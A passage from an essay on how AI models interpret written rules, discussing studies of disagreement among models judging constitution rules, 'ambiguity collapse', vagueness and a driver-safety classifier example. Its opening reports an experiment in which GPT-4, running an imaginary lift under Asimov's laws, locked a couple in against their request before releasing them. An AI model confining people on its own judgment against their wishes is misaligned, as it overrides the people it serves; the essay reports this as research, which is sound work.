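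A model that accepts written rules still has to interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who hadn't heard about a deadly virus outside asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in, then later released them on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

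He and colleagues then measured how much models differ over such rules. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%.

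Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model randomly departed from a shared verdict 13% of the time, about half of the conversations would lack unanimity. The 85% figure is much worse, and closer to the roughly 94% of cases in which five coin tosses would fail to match.

Telling all the models to follow the same principle of legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, usually reduced their disagreement. The researchers tested rewording separately, on five other rules. They had one model judge conversations under 12 interpretive principles and measured the spread of its verdicts, where 0 means complete agreement. The spread fell after rewording for all five rules. It fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when they changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty to one that responses must not "promote or condone" such things.

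Most of that improvement probably has little to do with vagueness. It is unclear whether a soup recipe complies with the first rule, because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the second, because it doesn't condone torture either. Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty to oppose something demands more than a duty not to promote it. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements don't necessarily match what the rule's writers intended.

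For the driver's classifier, the company could get perfect agreement with the rule "withhold the reply if she has been awake for 19 hours or more", because every model that can compare two numbers would apply it the same way. This would show that the rule is clear, but not that 19 hours is the right threshold, since a 15-hour rule would produce the same agreement. A rule such as "withhold the reply if she is too tired to drive safely" would produce more disagreement, but it would let models take the sedative into account. Lawyers face the same choice between rigid rules and flexible standards. He et al. argue that the value of flexibility depends on having institutions, such as courts of appeal, that can correct bad interpretations, and that AI developers mostly lack them.

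### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that trying to remove disagreement may be a mistake. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the deliberation through which people would ordinarily work out its meaning. The concept also covers vagueness. They argue that if models give different answers about what benefits humanity, that is a sign that reasonable people can disagree about it too. They would be more worried if the models all gave the same answer, because then nobody would notice that the models had chosen an interpretation.

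One of their examples is a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case. People who read a model's yes or no can't tell that the case was close, or why. The answer also looks like a neutral application of the law, although it depends on a judgement about what the law is for. Similarly, the driver's classifier gives the same yes in the borderline case of 19 hours as it does at 24, and neither answer shows that the company decided how many taxis are worth ordering to prevent one crash.

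The company must still either send the reply or withhold it, and it can't wait for a public debate about harm while the driver sits in the car park. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. They object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they describe, such as shifting authority from publicly accountable people to the model's designers.

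Vagueness itself may not be worth preserving. Lanius examines nine arguments that it is valuable and finds none conclusive, often because the benefit comes from some other feature of vague words. In one example, an emperor looking for a thief among 1,000 eunuchs knows only that the thief is tall, so he saves time by searching the tallest first. This works because height comes in degrees, and it would work equally well if "tall" had an exact cut-off at the 500th eunuch. Similarly, much of what a yes-or-no verdict loses in the driver's case is information about degree, which the company could keep by recording the score.

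Lanius, though, is discussing why individual speakers choose vague words in conversation, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues are mainly concerned with who gets to settle what contested words mean. The driver can't tell from a score of 0.52 whom to complain to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a procedure described by Dave Willner, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy, who can change it. This is a form of abstention, so there is still a boundary between the cases the model decides and those it sends back. Where that boundary falls depends on how many paraphrases there are and how they differ.

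The need for a verdict justifies only a decision about this reply, which needn't be a ruling on the word "harmful". Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention judges who settle the dispute in front of them and leave the larger question open. Likewise, the company could announce that it shows a warning from 18 hours without claiming that harm begins there.

Fixing a threshold also requires keeping the raters' original labels. Engineers might save money by training the next classifier on the current one's decisions, but it could then learn the same kind of steep curve that majority labels produce. With such a curve, a manager who later reconsidered how to weigh false positives against false negatives could hardly change which cases count as harmful by moving the threshold.
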